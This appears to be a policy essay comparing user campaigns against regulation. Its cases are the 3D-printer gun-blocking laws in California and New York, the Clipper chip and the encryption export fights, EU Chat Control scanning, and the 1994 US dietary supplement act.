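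The coalition is fairly independent of industry. The Association of 3D Printing, a trade group, supported both states' legislation, although its chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb "it's not going to work". ABC7 New York reported that New York had written its law in partnership with printer manufacturers. Many users were therefore opposing a rule that part of the industry accepted. But printer sellers such as MatterHackers opposed AB 2047, and the aerospace firms had their own interest. The June draft exempted printers made and sold exclusively for aerospace and similar businesses, but this would not have helped an engineer using an ordinary shop-bought machine.

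### What the opponents won in California

Opponents never came close to defeating AB 2047. The Assembly first passed it 58 to 19 in May 2026. On August 31 the Senate passed an amended version 30 to 10 and the Assembly agreed to the changes 60 to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it along with nine other gun bills, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) announced on September 26.

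The bill's text changed far more than the votes did. The original February version would have had the state certify detection algorithms and made it a crime to sell a modified printer, whether or not the seller meant to help anyone make a gun. By June, amendments had dropped the certification and required criminal intent. In August, legislators rewrote most of the rest, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show.

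| | June draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of sales ban | December 1, 2029 | One year after state guidance, which depends on an outside standard |
| Proof of compliance | Manufacturers attest to the lock in each model; the state lists the models | The state may ask for attestations |
| Disabling the lock in order to make guns | Misdemeanour | No new crime |
| Selling a printer without the lock | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 | Unlawful, with no penalty specified |
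| Exemptions | Police, licensed gun makers, some engineering firms, film props, private resale of older printers | Film props; the state may add others |

The outside standard has to come from ASTM International, an organisation that writes technical standards for industry. From July 2027 California's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking gun printing. If the department finds that a published standard shows blocking to be technologically feasible, it has two years to write its guidance. If ASTM has not published one by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

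Kerry Stevenson of Fabbaloo wrote that the bill was "effectively neutered". Stevenson (2026) argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that no standard can work, and that ASTM will never issue one, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects. That is too confident, because ASTM can publish a standard that tolerates errors. Committee staff heard in June that ASTM expected to publish a few months before September 2028. If it does, and the department accepts the standard and uses its full two years, the ban will begin in about mid-2031. The department may also set stricter requirements than ASTM's.

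It is hard to tell how much of this the opponents caused. Their letters had attacked the crime, the attestations and the state's role in judging algorithms, and all three disappeared or shrank. But the August rewrite came out of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost the state. The Public Safety Committee's staff had also already doubted that the Department of Justice had the technical skill to write standards. The opponents also lost an exemption in the June draft that would have let a hobbyist sell an old printer privately. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, omits it.

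Stevenson, writing for people who own and sell printers, thought the amendments seemed to suit everyone, and credited David Tobin, who led a campaign against the printer bills. But the gun lobby, part of the same alliance, still wanted a veto. On September 1, after the amendments, NRA-ILA's *California* (2026) urged members to call the governor. It described the bill as a "phantom regulation" and cited 3D-printing professionals who said the technology could not exist. Hobbyists made the same argument, and California's Democratic legislators were probably more willing to hear it from them than from the NRA.

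EFF also opposed the measure New York passed, even though the state had amended it before passage. *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) calls it a mandate for surveillance and censorship and urges other states not to copy it.

### The arguments waiting for a court

In August 2026 the NRA and other gun groups sued New York over a different part of the same budget, a ban on selling pistols that a buyer could easily convert into machine guns (Vielkind, 2026, *Gun groups sue over NY law*). The suit does not challenge the printer mandate, and a challenge to either state's mandate would be difficult for now because neither state has written the rules that a printer must meet.

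The California Rifle and Pistol Association argues that AB 2047 violates the Second Amendment. Judiciary Committee staff considered that claim weak because the bill regulates the commercial sale of machines, not guns themselves.

Opponents were less sure about free speech. A law that forces manufacturers to install particular software might count as compelling them to speak, if computer code is speech, as programmers argued in the 1990s when they fought limits on encryption. Early in 2026, in a case about New Jersey's ban on distributing files for printing guns, a federal appeals court held that the constitution protects code only when the code expresses something, and that whoever sues has to show that it does. A manufacturer might struggle to meet that test, because a blocking algorithm mainly controls a machine.

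## How did computer users fight limits on encryption?

Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to scramble and unscramble a message. Until the 1970s governments and armies had nearly all the good systems. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that gives each person two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message to that person, but only the private key, which the owner keeps, will unscramble it. Strangers can therefore write to each other in secret without first meeting to agree on a key. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which brought the method to people with ordinary computers.

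American police could tap a telephone with a court order, but they would not be able to understand an encrypted call. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had seen civilian encryption as a threat since the 1970s. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the government's attempts in the 1990s to make sure it could still decode encrypted communications.

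### How the Clipper chip worked

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that would scramble telephone calls but let police listen with a court order. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of every key. Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government would keep a copy split into two halves that worked only together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would hold one half and the Treasury the other.

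When two people began a secure call, their phones agreed on a temporary key for that call. The chip also sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number and the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key. Police with a court order would record the call, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their halves of the permanent key. The joined halves would unlock the temporary key, which would unlock the call. The phone at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid access field, so the chip had a device lock built in.

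Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but the government planned to buy so many that officials expected other buyers to follow. It also kept the chip's encryption method, Skipjack, secret. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who led an outside review of Skipjack, found it very strong and became the chip's best-known independent defender. Supporters argued that Clipper would give law-abiding people better encryption than they could buy anywhere else, while police would keep their existing power to wiretap.

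### The experts' letter and the petition

NIST asked for public comments in the summer of 1993, and only two of the 320 it received were favourable. Some critics did not trust the government to hold the keys. Companies objected to an expensive chip from a single supplier, and people who already used encryption feared that the government would next ban all other encryption.

The most committed opponents were programmers, engineers and hackers who planned their campaign on the cypherpunks mailing list. They organised a boycott of AT&T, which had agreed to put the chip in a new phone. Gun owners later boycotted Smith & Wesson, but the cypherpunks were probably too few to trouble a company as large as AT&T.

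On January 24, 1994, more than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates, including Diffie, Hellman and Zimmermann, wrote to President Clinton asking him to withdraw the Clipper plan. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the membership group that had organised the letter, then invited the public to sign its *Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper* by sending an email containing the words "I oppose Clipper".

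More than 47,000 people had signed by April 29, when CPSR delivered the petition to the White House. CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) called it the largest electronic petition to date. The signatures came from people at more than 1,300 companies, including IBM and Microsoft, and more than 850 colleges and universities. Nearly a thousand came from government and military addresses. People signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Kehl and colleagues put the total at over 50,000, perhaps because people kept signing after the delivery.

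A Time/CNN poll that spring found that 80% of Americans opposed Clipper. Few had probably thought much about key escrow before the poll, so they probably opposed it out of a general dislike of government eavesdropping. Still, the petitioners were on the side of the majority, unlike gun owners after Sandy Hook. The administration had already adopted the technology as a federal standard in February, within weeks of the experts' letter.

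### The split over a voluntary Clipper

The opponents had looked united in May 1993, when the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group, a coalition of more than 50 companies and advocacy groups, wrote to Clinton with its concerns. Jerry Berman, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), chaired the coalition. The signatories included Apple, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft as well as the ACLU and CPSR (EFF, 1993). A week later the group sent more than 100 questions, including why the government would not protect its own classified information with Clipper if it was so confident in the chip. New Jersey gun owners had a similar complaint when the state exempted police from its smart-gun law.

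On December 6 the working group told Clinton that it tentatively accepted Clipper's encryption scheme, but only as a voluntary alternative to the encryption products already on sale. Two days later CPSR wrote to him to disown that position. *CPSR Letter to Clinton* (Sobel, 1993), which CPSR's lawyer posted to the cypherpunks list, called the group's acceptance a "grave mistake" and denied that the group spoke for computer users. CPSR alleged that the companies were ready to endorse Clipper because they wanted to sell more encryption abroad and the NSA influenced export rules.

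EFF's position was more defensible than CPSR acknowledged. Its condition that Clipper stay voluntary would have protected PGP and every other program without escrow, which users feared losing. CPSR replied, as the petition did, that the standard would not stay voluntary once government purchases had driven out its competitors. Clipper did stay voluntary, and the market was free to reject it and did. But it failed during a campaign that treated any version as unacceptable, so nobody can say whether it would also have failed without that opposition.

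The quarrel also distinguishes the users from the industry more clearly than the petition does. CPSR met the hardest test of independence by publicly opposing companies that had been its allies, over a bargain that would have suited those companies.

### What Matt Blaze found

In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption and block police access. The receiving chip had no way to check whether the access field really contained the key to the call. It tested only a 16-bit checksum, a short number that computers use to detect errors. About one random field in 65,536 would pass, and a computer could keep trying until it found one. Police who then obtained both halves of the permanent key still could not recover the key to the call. The search took too long to run before every phone call, but it would have suited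 email, for which the government was planning a similar chip.

The flaw mattered because police access was the only reason to prefer Clipper to ordinary encryption, and a criminal with some technical skill could now use Skipjack while blocking that access. It did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. Diffie had warned Congress a year earlier that the access field would be easy to bypass, and Blaze demonstrated a way to do it. Government engineers had kept the design from public review. A longer checksum would have made Blaze's trick much harder, so he had not shown that key escrow could never work. But the administration could no longer cite expert review as a reason to trust the design, because Denning's panel had reported on the cipher and the fault was in the system around it.

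### Users, scientists and exporters

Clipper was already in trouble when Blaze published the paper that Kehl and colleagues call the final blow to it. Hardly anyone outside government bought the phones. Because the scheme was voluntary, its opponents only had to persuade people not to buy in, rather than win a vote in Congress. Most buyers were likely to stay away anyway, because PGP was free and gave the government no key. A later ban could not have removed PGP from circulation, because its users had copied it around the world, as people now do with open-weight models.

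Exporters did more to end the other limit. Until 1996 American law classed encryption software as a munition. Companies could not freely sell products with long keys abroad. Longer keys are harder to break because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Many firms made a weaker version for foreign customers or stayed out of the market. By the mid-1990s experts were forecasting billions of dollars in lost sales, while foreign companies sold strong encryption. These were large losses for a small number of firms, the kind of group that Olson expected to organise most easily.

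Users and scientists fought the export rules too. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years because PGP had spread overseas, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that the program's source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing.

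In 1996 the administration moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list and offered to let companies export stronger products if they kept copies of the keys. This was close to the bargain that CPSR had accused the companies of wanting. Industry and public-interest groups both pressed the administration to drop the key requirement, and in September 1999 the White House lifted nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption. The exporters would probably have won freer trade without help, but it is less certain that they would have avoided escrow, because many of them had been willing to accept Clipper in 1993. The final rules probably left out escrow partly because users and scientists opposed any stored key.

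### The European plan to scan messages

In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed a regulation against online child sexual abuse that opponents call Chat Control. It would have let authorities order a messaging service to search its users' messages, even on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read them. The company running such a service cannot search the messages itself, so the user's phone would have to check each message before encrypting it, which engineers call client-side scanning.

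Scanning software can look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. It finds known images by comparing a fingerprint of each picture with fingerprints of images that investigators have already confirmed. To find new images or grooming, it has to use a classifier that estimates how suspicious something looks, which makes far more mistakes than matching fingerprints.

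Supporters of scanning argue that detection by the service is sometimes the only way anyone learns of these crimes. In a private chat between an abuser and a child, or between two abusers, there may be nobody willing or able to call the police. The images also keep circulating for years, and each new copy harms the child again. Opponents cannot rely on Mill's objection to paternalism here, because the harm falls on people who never agreed to any risk. A search for known images need not reveal anything about the messages that do not match. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, calls this method effective and protective of privacy.

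Encryption can also limit what police obtain with a warrant. Even if they persuade a judge that a particular person is abusing children, they may get only unreadable data from the messaging company. In 2014 James Comey, then head of the FBI, warned that encrypted phones would let people place themselves beyond the law.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) reports that the charity found more abuse material in 2025 than in any earlier year. The number of AI-generated videos rose by 26,395%, to about 265 times the previous count, which suggests that the starting number was small. The statement also warned that reports to police would probably fall if companies lost their legal authority to scan, as happened during a gap in the law in 2021.

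Scientists have objected most firmly to weakening encryption and to scanning for unknown images. More than 500 signed an open letter in September 2025 arguing that any on-device detection undermines the purpose of end-to-end encryption. Breyer, in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, quotes their warning that no machine-learning method can find unknown images without "a large number of errors", and that people can evade all the known methods. The scientists also doubted that detectors could work acceptably across hundreds of millions of users.

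Their concern about errors depends on how rare the material is. In 2023 Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items and found 32,000 that were illegal, according to a Commission report cited in EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages!* (2026), a letter from European civil-liberties groups. That is about 0.00027%, or one item in 366,000. The letter gives the share as 0.000002735%, which is a hundred times too low. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless item in 10,000 would raise about 1.2 million false alarms across 11.7 billion items, or 37 for each illegal item Microsoft found.

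EDRi also cites error rates of 13% to 20% for existing tools. These must be shares of the flagged items, because a 13% error rate across everything on a service of Microsoft's size would have produced 1.5 billion false alarms. If so, at least four in five flags were correct, which is much better than EDRi implies, though a wrong flag can still lead to a police report about an innocent parent.

Critics add that determined abusers will move to software that does not scan. Some will, but Microsoft's 32,000 items came from services that already scanned, so many offenders do not take even simple precautions. A harder objection to answer is that a phone that checks messages against one secret list could check them against another. EFF makes the same objection to printers that check for gun parts.

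### Who fought it

The campaign began with civil-society and professional groups, 73 of which asked the Commission to withdraw the plan in a letter published by Statewatch in June 2022 (Statewatch, 2022). The European Parliament rejected indiscriminate scanning in 2023, but national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, could not agree on a position. In July 2025 Denmark took over the chair of the Council and made the proposal a priority.

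A Danish software engineer who gives only his first name, Joachim, was embarrassed by this and built Fight Chat Control, a website that tracks each country's position and helps people email their representatives. He writes that he paid for it himself, takes no donations and belongs to no party or organisation involved. By his own account, hundreds of politicians came out against the proposal within weeks. Denmark withdrew its scanning plan that October. In November the governments agreed on a version that left scanning to the companies and excluded encrypted messages. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025) called this "a win for encryption".

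Besides Joachim's emails, another reason was that Germany came out against scanning people's messages without suspicion. Germany's size matters because a law of this kind needs the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population. German politicians had heard from lawyers and scientists as well as voters. The timing suggests that public pressure helped, but the evidence does not show how much.

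Firms took part on both sides. Soverin's *Open letter to the EU member states*, from European companies that sell private email and similar services, described privacy as a selling point that large American companies could not match. Two individual signatories of EDRi's letter, Matthias Pfau and Arne Möhle, co-founded the encrypted email provider Tuta, but most of its signatories were digital-rights groups, along with others such as the German federal bar and a sex workers' alliance. The ten signatories of the IWF's statement were mainly companies and trade associations, including Aylo, which owns large pornography sites. A commercial interest in selling privacy or in having legal cover for scanning does not rule out sincere concern for privacy or for children.

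### Where the law stands

Companies may currently scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. Their earlier temporary authority lapsed on April 3, 2026, and in July Parliament voted 331 to 304 to consider a replacement under an urgent procedure. That Privacy Guy's *chat control the 415 who failed you*, from a blog hostile to the law, explains that opponents then had little chance because they needed 361 votes, a majority of all the seats, so every absent member in effect helped the law to pass. In 2013, the voting rules had instead favored the opponents of American background checks. The new regulation lasts until April 3, 2028, and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

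Negotiators are still fighting over the permanent law. Parliament wants searches to target named suspects, with a judge's approval, and to look only for known images. At least nine governments want to let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages, including for new images and grooming. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reported on December 1 that the two sides had provisionally left encrypted messages out. That became less certain the same day, when a leaked paper showed that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted chats. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), published on the German site netzpolitik.org, reported the German Bar Association's warning that the change could allow scanning on the phone itself.

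Nearly 600 scientists had just signed another protest, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The IWF meanwhile told the Irish government that children were at risk unless the EU agreed "without delay" (O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The last scheduled talks are on December 8, 2026. If they fail, the temporary law will stay in force.

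### Britain and Apple's backups

British users had far less chance to organise against an order to Apple. In February 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the government had secretly ordered the company to provide access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of what a customer stores on Apple's servers with keys Apple does not hold. British law forbids a company to disclose such an order, so Apple could not confirm it.

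Two weeks after the report, Apple withdrew the setting in Britain instead of building a way around it. It also went to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, which in April refused to keep the case's existence secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its demand, which had reportedly covered customers worldwide. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order limited to British users.

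Most of the visible opposition to the order came from Apple and the American government. Privacy groups brought their own legal challenge, but ordinary users learned of the order only through a leak, and its first effect on them was the loss of the stronger encryption setting. Supporters of the order can point out that Apple already holds the keys to most customers' backups and hands over data under valid warrants without disaster. Customers who had chosen the stronger setting had decided not to risk letting Apple hold their keys, and some of them, such as journalists and people hiding from violent partners, had good reason.

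### Why the coalition could say the rule was dangerous

Drivers and motorcyclists mostly argued that the risk was theirs to take. Encryption users could argue that limits on encryption would put other people at risk as well, because encryption protects bank payments, medical records and the phones of police officers. If a messaging company builds in a weakness for the police, every copy of the app has that weakness.

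Outsiders have broken into systems built for lawful wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005 intruders turned on the wiretapping functions in a Greek mobile network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. American security agencies then advised people in sensitive positions to use end-to-end encrypted messages. Both cases involved telephone networks rather than escrowed keys or scanning software. They show that lawful access attracts intruders, but not how often a well-defended version would fail.

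The argument also had unusually credible advocates. Diffie and Blaze were experts who could explain the danger, and many of the scientists who signed the European letters had no product to sell. But defenders of a scanning law have an advantage in evidence, because they can count abuse images, while nobody can count the thefts and stalkings that encryption prevented.

The security argument is much weaker when a message is not encrypted, since the company can already read it. Opponents of scanning these messages have to rely on privacy and the danger of false accusation, and they have had less success. European governments dropped mandatory scanning of encrypted chats in 2025 but renewed voluntary scanning of unencrypted ones in 2026. Renewal was also easier because companies were already scanning and wanted to continue.

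Parliament's proposal to target suspects would answer much of the objection to mass surveillance. But in an encrypted app, searching even one suspect's messages would require either a way to break into that person's phone or scanning software that the company could activate on anyone's phone.

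## Was the supplement campaign a users' movement or a sales campaign?

In 1993 and 1994, Americans who took vitamins, minerals and herbs sent Congress a huge number of letters attacking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines. A chain of vitamin shops had printed many of the letters, and customers signed them at cardboard desks in its stores. Congress responded with a 1994 law that still governs these products, which it calls dietary supplements. Supplement users and sellers mostly asked for the same things, whereas computer users had publicly broken with companies on their own side over the Clipper chip.

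### The vitamin letters of the 1970s

The FDA first proposed limits on high-dose vitamins in 1962 and issued final rules in 1973. The rules would have classified most vitamin and mineral products with more than 150% of the recommended daily allowance as drugs, according to Hegefeld (2000) in *Overview of Federal Regulation of Dietary Supplements*. The agency had also wanted labels to say that ordinary food supplies plenty of vitamins, but it dropped the idea after hearings, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *The FDA, Vitamins, and the Dietary Supplement Industry*. Jukes, in *Fleecing the Public*, pointed out that people could still take several weaker tablets a day under the rules.

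Even so, many vitamin users felt insulted. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* summarises the historian Rima Apple's account of their letters, in which they accused the FDA of "treating the American people like children". NutraIngredients-USA's *A look back at the Proxmire Amendments* (2024), a trade-press history, repeats a claim that Congress received more letters about vitamins than about Watergate.

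Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat who took vitamins himself, led the effort to stop the rules. His amendment barred the FDA from capping the strength of vitamins and minerals, from restricting how makers combined them, and from calling a product a drug only because it was strong. The FDA could still act against dangerous products.

The House passed the bill containing the vitamin amendment by 375 to 5 and the Senate by 90 to 2, according to the White House file on the bill (Cannon 1976, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 7988*). Those margins are weak evidence of support for the amendment, because the bill's main purpose was to fund research on diseases of the heart, lungs and blood. Gerald Ford, who had signed the repeal of the seat-belt interlock eighteen months earlier, signed this bill in April 1976. He had co-sponsored a similar vitamin bill as a congressman in 1973. After further defeats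 in court, the FDA withdrew its vitamin rules in 1979.

The National Health Federation was the main group behind earlier versions of the amendment. Dickinson (2007), in *A Personal History of the Council for Responsible Nutrition*, writes that it represented consumers but also raised money from the industry. Dickinson worked for the Council, a trade association that the group attacked for accepting a compromise, so she had reason to describe the federation unfavorably. The attack also shows that a group with industry money could still turn on part of the industry.

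Jarvis was harsher, writing in *Letters* that manufacturers and the health-food trade were the amendment's main backers. Consumers Union and the American Association of Retired Persons opposed it. Both groups spoke for consumers in general, while the letter writers spoke for people who already took vitamins and wanted to keep taking them.

### What the FDA proposed after 1990

In 1989 about 1,500 people fell ill with a painful muscle and blood disorder, and 38 died, after taking L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold for sleep and depression. Investigators traced most cases to one manufacturer's product, which was probably contaminated. The FDA took the outbreak as a warning about the whole supplement market.

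The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 let food companies claim that a nutrient prevents disease only if there was "significant scientific agreement" for it. Congress left the FDA to choose a standard for supplements, and the agency proposed using the same one. Congress then postponed the rules for supplements until the end of 1993.

In June 1993 the FDA published its labelling proposal along with a notice asking for comments on the safety of supplements. In the notice, the FDA raised the possibility of limiting vitamin doses, treating amino acids as unapproved food additives, and classing many herbs as unsafe or as medicines. Users feared that they would lose the products or have to pay for a prescription. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress Fails to Halt Curbs on Vitamin Labels* reported critics' example of a person who took 1,000 milligrams of vitamin C for a cold and might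 have to swallow 16 or 17 tablets to get that dose.

Users had some reason to distrust the FDA. In 1992 armed officers raided the clinic of Jonathan Wright, a doctor in Washington State who gave patients vitamin B12 injections. The following year a federal appeals court rejected the FDA's theory that black currant oil became a food additive when a maker put it in a capsule. The judges called this an "Alice-in-Wonderland approach" that would shift the burden of proving safety to manufacturers.

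### How the campaign worked

The best-known users' group, Citizens for Health, campaigned against the FDA's plans. One of its former leaders says in Natural Products Insider's *Fighting for DSHEA at the Grassroots Level* that "industry members" founded it in 1990 and that it grew to 165 chapters by 1993. Joe Bassett, a co-founder, owned a health-food shop in Ohio.

Health-food shops did much of the organising. Staff at two California shops collected about 1,800 petition signatures a week from August 1993 and sent them to Citizens for Health, the Los Angeles Times reported. Shops across the country held a "blackout day" on which they covered supplements in black cloth and refused to sell them. The Los Angeles Times article *The Potent Politics of Vitamins* describes shops that supplied sample letters and free phone lines, and some that gave discounts to customers who took part. The discounts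 were selective incentives in Olson's sense, because only participants received them.

A television advertisement showed a SWAT team breaking into the actor Mel Gibson's house to seize his vitamins. The Nutritional Health Alliance, whose members included some of the largest vitamin companies, sent a brochure telling people to write to Congress or "kiss your supplements goodby".

Senator Barbara Boxer of California received 35,000 letters about supplements in 1993. That was nearly as many as she received about the economy and twice as many as about education.

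GNC, the largest chain of vitamin shops, began its own letter drive only after Congress had adjourned in 1993 without passing the bill GNC wanted. Horn (2024), in *Greg Horn's business of nutrition*, recalls planning the drive at GNC's headquarters. He says GNC conceived it, paid for it, and covered about half the industry's multimillion-dollar spending on the bill. The company shipped cardboard desks and printed letters to its own shops and to independent competitors, and checked that its staff were asking every customer to sign. Horn says the drive produced about 2.5 million letters.

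Others in the trade claim some of that credit. In WholeFoods Magazine's *Industry Trailblazers and the Fight for Health Freedom*, one manufacturer says independent shops made all the difference, while the head of Nature's Plus says his own company played the biggest part. All of them sold supplements, so they are arguing about which seller did the most. But Boxer's 35,000 letters came before GNC's drive, so GNC cannot have created the protest. Other shops and Citizens for Health were already encouraging it, though.

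### Was the threatened ban real?

Holmes (1994) quotes a press release warning that people would need a prescription to buy chamomile tea. Bruce Silverglade of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that supported the labelling rules, called the claim of a ban "the big lie of 1993". FDA officials said the agency had no plans to adopt any of the options in its notice, and that makers could keep selling safe products if they removed unproven claims from the labels.

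The campaign wrongly said that the FDA was about to take everyone's vitamins away, though it was right that the agency was considering limits on what people could buy. The FDA's notice discussed restrictions that could have removed some amino acids and herbs from shops and lowered the doses in many vitamin pills.

The campaign also treated two disputes as one. Users cared mainly about access to products, while manufacturers also wanted to advertise health benefits without the FDA's approval. Late in 1993 Representative Henry Waxman, who had written the labelling law, offered a compromise that would have protected access and postponed the decision about claims. His bill never reached a vote. Users who distrusted the FDA might have rejected it, because the agency could still have acted against products it considered harmful. But the industry kept campaigning for a bill that also loosened the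 rules on claims.

### How independent were the users?

The campaign fails the funding test because GNC and other companies paid for most of it. At a trade convention in July 1994, sellers pledged as much as $50,000 each, and the industry spent more than $2 million lobbying Congress. The campaign was run in the name of users, who gave time and signatures but did not fund it.

The campaign passes the membership test because the people who signed used the products. About 100 million Americans took supplements at least occasionally. Some did far more than sign a letter. WholeFoods Magazine's *DSHEA Through a Retailer's Eyes* describes Rosemary Minervini, a dental hygienist from Kansas City who took three months' leave and toured several states at her own expense to speak in health-food shops. Still, the 2.5 million letters are weaker evidence of how strongly people felt than the number suggests.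 It takes a minute to sign a printed letter when a shop assistant asks, and nobody knows how many signers would have written one themselves.

Companies and shopkeepers largely set the demands. Utah manufacturers and a group led by Rae Howard, who owned health-food shops there, prepared the original bill. Howard took it to Senator Orrin Hatch, whose state was home to many supplement makers, and he immediately agreed to introduce it. On the last night of negotiations over the final text, congressional staff let only one industry representative take part, a lawyer for the Council for Responsible Nutrition. Users had wanted access to supplements long before this bill, but the advertising clauses came from the trade.

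The campaign showed little willingness to oppose the industry. Some California users started a petition to recall Waxman, although the Constitution provides no way to recall a member of Congress. The public-relations adviser to GNC and the main retailers' association told Holmes that he would not necessarily have recommended the petition. That suggests the users were hard to control, but they were still attacking the industry's chief opponent. Researchers at Duke University had found that more than half the brands they examined of one supplement were indigestible, so an independent users' group might have demanded that manufacturers test their pills. The letter drive instead asked Congress to restrain the FDA.

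The supplement campaign was mostly a sales campaign that included a genuine users' movement. The letters of the 1970s suggest that users would have fought limits on their vitamins even without GNC, and Congress would probably have protected access in some form. But users alone would probably not have won such loose rules on claims. Citizens for Health is a mixed case, because shopkeepers helped found it but James Turner, a consumer lawyer, led it from 1992.

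When President Clinton signed the law, he credited an "unofficial army of nutritionally conscious people" (Clinton (1994), in *Statement on Signing the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*). He also thanked legislators and mentioned manufacturers, but he did not mention the shops that had equipped these campaigners.

### What the 1994 law changed

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act put herbs and amino acids in the same category as vitamins and treated them all as food. It stopped the FDA from calling their ingredients food additives, which manufacturers must show to be safe before use. A supplement company can sell its product without approval, while a drug company must first prove that its product is safe and effective.

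U.S. Congress' *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (1994) requires the FDA, before removing a product, to show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label recommends. The government bears the burden of proof on every element, and a court decides the matter afresh instead of deferring to the agency. The health secretary can act faster against an imminent hazard, but must then begin formal proceedings to confirm the decision.

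Ingredients that were not on the American market before October 15, 1994 face a stricter rule. In most cases the manufacturer must send the FDA its evidence of safety at least 75 days before selling the product. The product does not need the agency's approval, but if the agency objects, it can warn the company or go to court.

Companies may also say that a supplement supports a part or function of the body, such as the immune system, if they have evidence for the statement. They may not claim that it treats or prevents a disease, and the label must include a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the company's statement. Congressional staff added the disclaimer on the last night of negotiations. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's board nearly opposed the whole bill over the changes, Dickinson writes, but the disclaimer did not hurt sales.

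### Ephedra and the burden of proof

Ephedra is a herb containing stimulants called ephedrine alkaloids, and companies sold it for weight loss and energy. In Senate testimony in October 1993, the FDA named it among the risky herbs. The agency did not propose a limit until June 1997, when it suggested a maximum of 8 milligrams per serving. In 1999 Congress's auditors found the evidence for that figure too weak, and the FDA withdrew the proposed limit the next year.

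The law did not require companies to report injuries. One manufacturer had withheld more than 13,000 complaints, according to Science-Based Medicine, a site critical of alternative medicine. Pressure grew after Steve Bechler, a Baltimore Orioles pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke in February 2003. Illinois banned the herb that May, and New York and California followed. The FDA published its own ban on February 11, 2004, and it took effect on April 12.

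The manufacturer Nutraceutical sued in Utah, arguing that the FDA had not proved that low doses were dangerous. Judge Tena Campbell agreed on April 13, 2005 (364 F. Supp. 2d 1310). The FDA had reasoned that even a modest risk is unreasonable if the product does little good. Campbell held that this reasoning forced companies to prove a benefit, which the 1994 Act did not require.

A federal appeals court reversed that decision on August 17, 2006, in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*, 459 F.3d 1033. The judges held that the FDA could weigh risks against benefits and that it had enough evidence to ban ephedra at any dose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007.

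Defenders of the Act can say that the FDA won, so the burden of proof can be met. Calls to poison centres about ephedra fell from about 10,000 in 2002 to fewer than 200 in 2013. But more than ten years passed between the Senate testimony and the ban. The burden of proof caused only part of that delay. The FDA's 1997 case was also weak, and the agency lacked the companies' complaint files. A 2006 law now requires companies to report serious injuries.

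According to Science-Based Medicine, ephedrine alkaloids were the only ingredient the FDA had banned in more than 20 years under the Act. That count leaves out a quicker method the agency has used against some synthetic stimulants, which is to warn sellers that a substance does not meet the Act's definition of a dietary ingredient. With this method, the FDA does not have to prove that the substance is dangerous.

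### Health freedom in government

Members of the health-freedom movement, which includes the National Health Federation and Citizens for Health, believe people should be able to choose treatments and supplements without the approval of regulators or the medical profession. In October 2024, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an ally of the movement, accused the FDA of suppressing vitamins, among other things, and promised to end its "war on public health". He became health secretary in February 2025.

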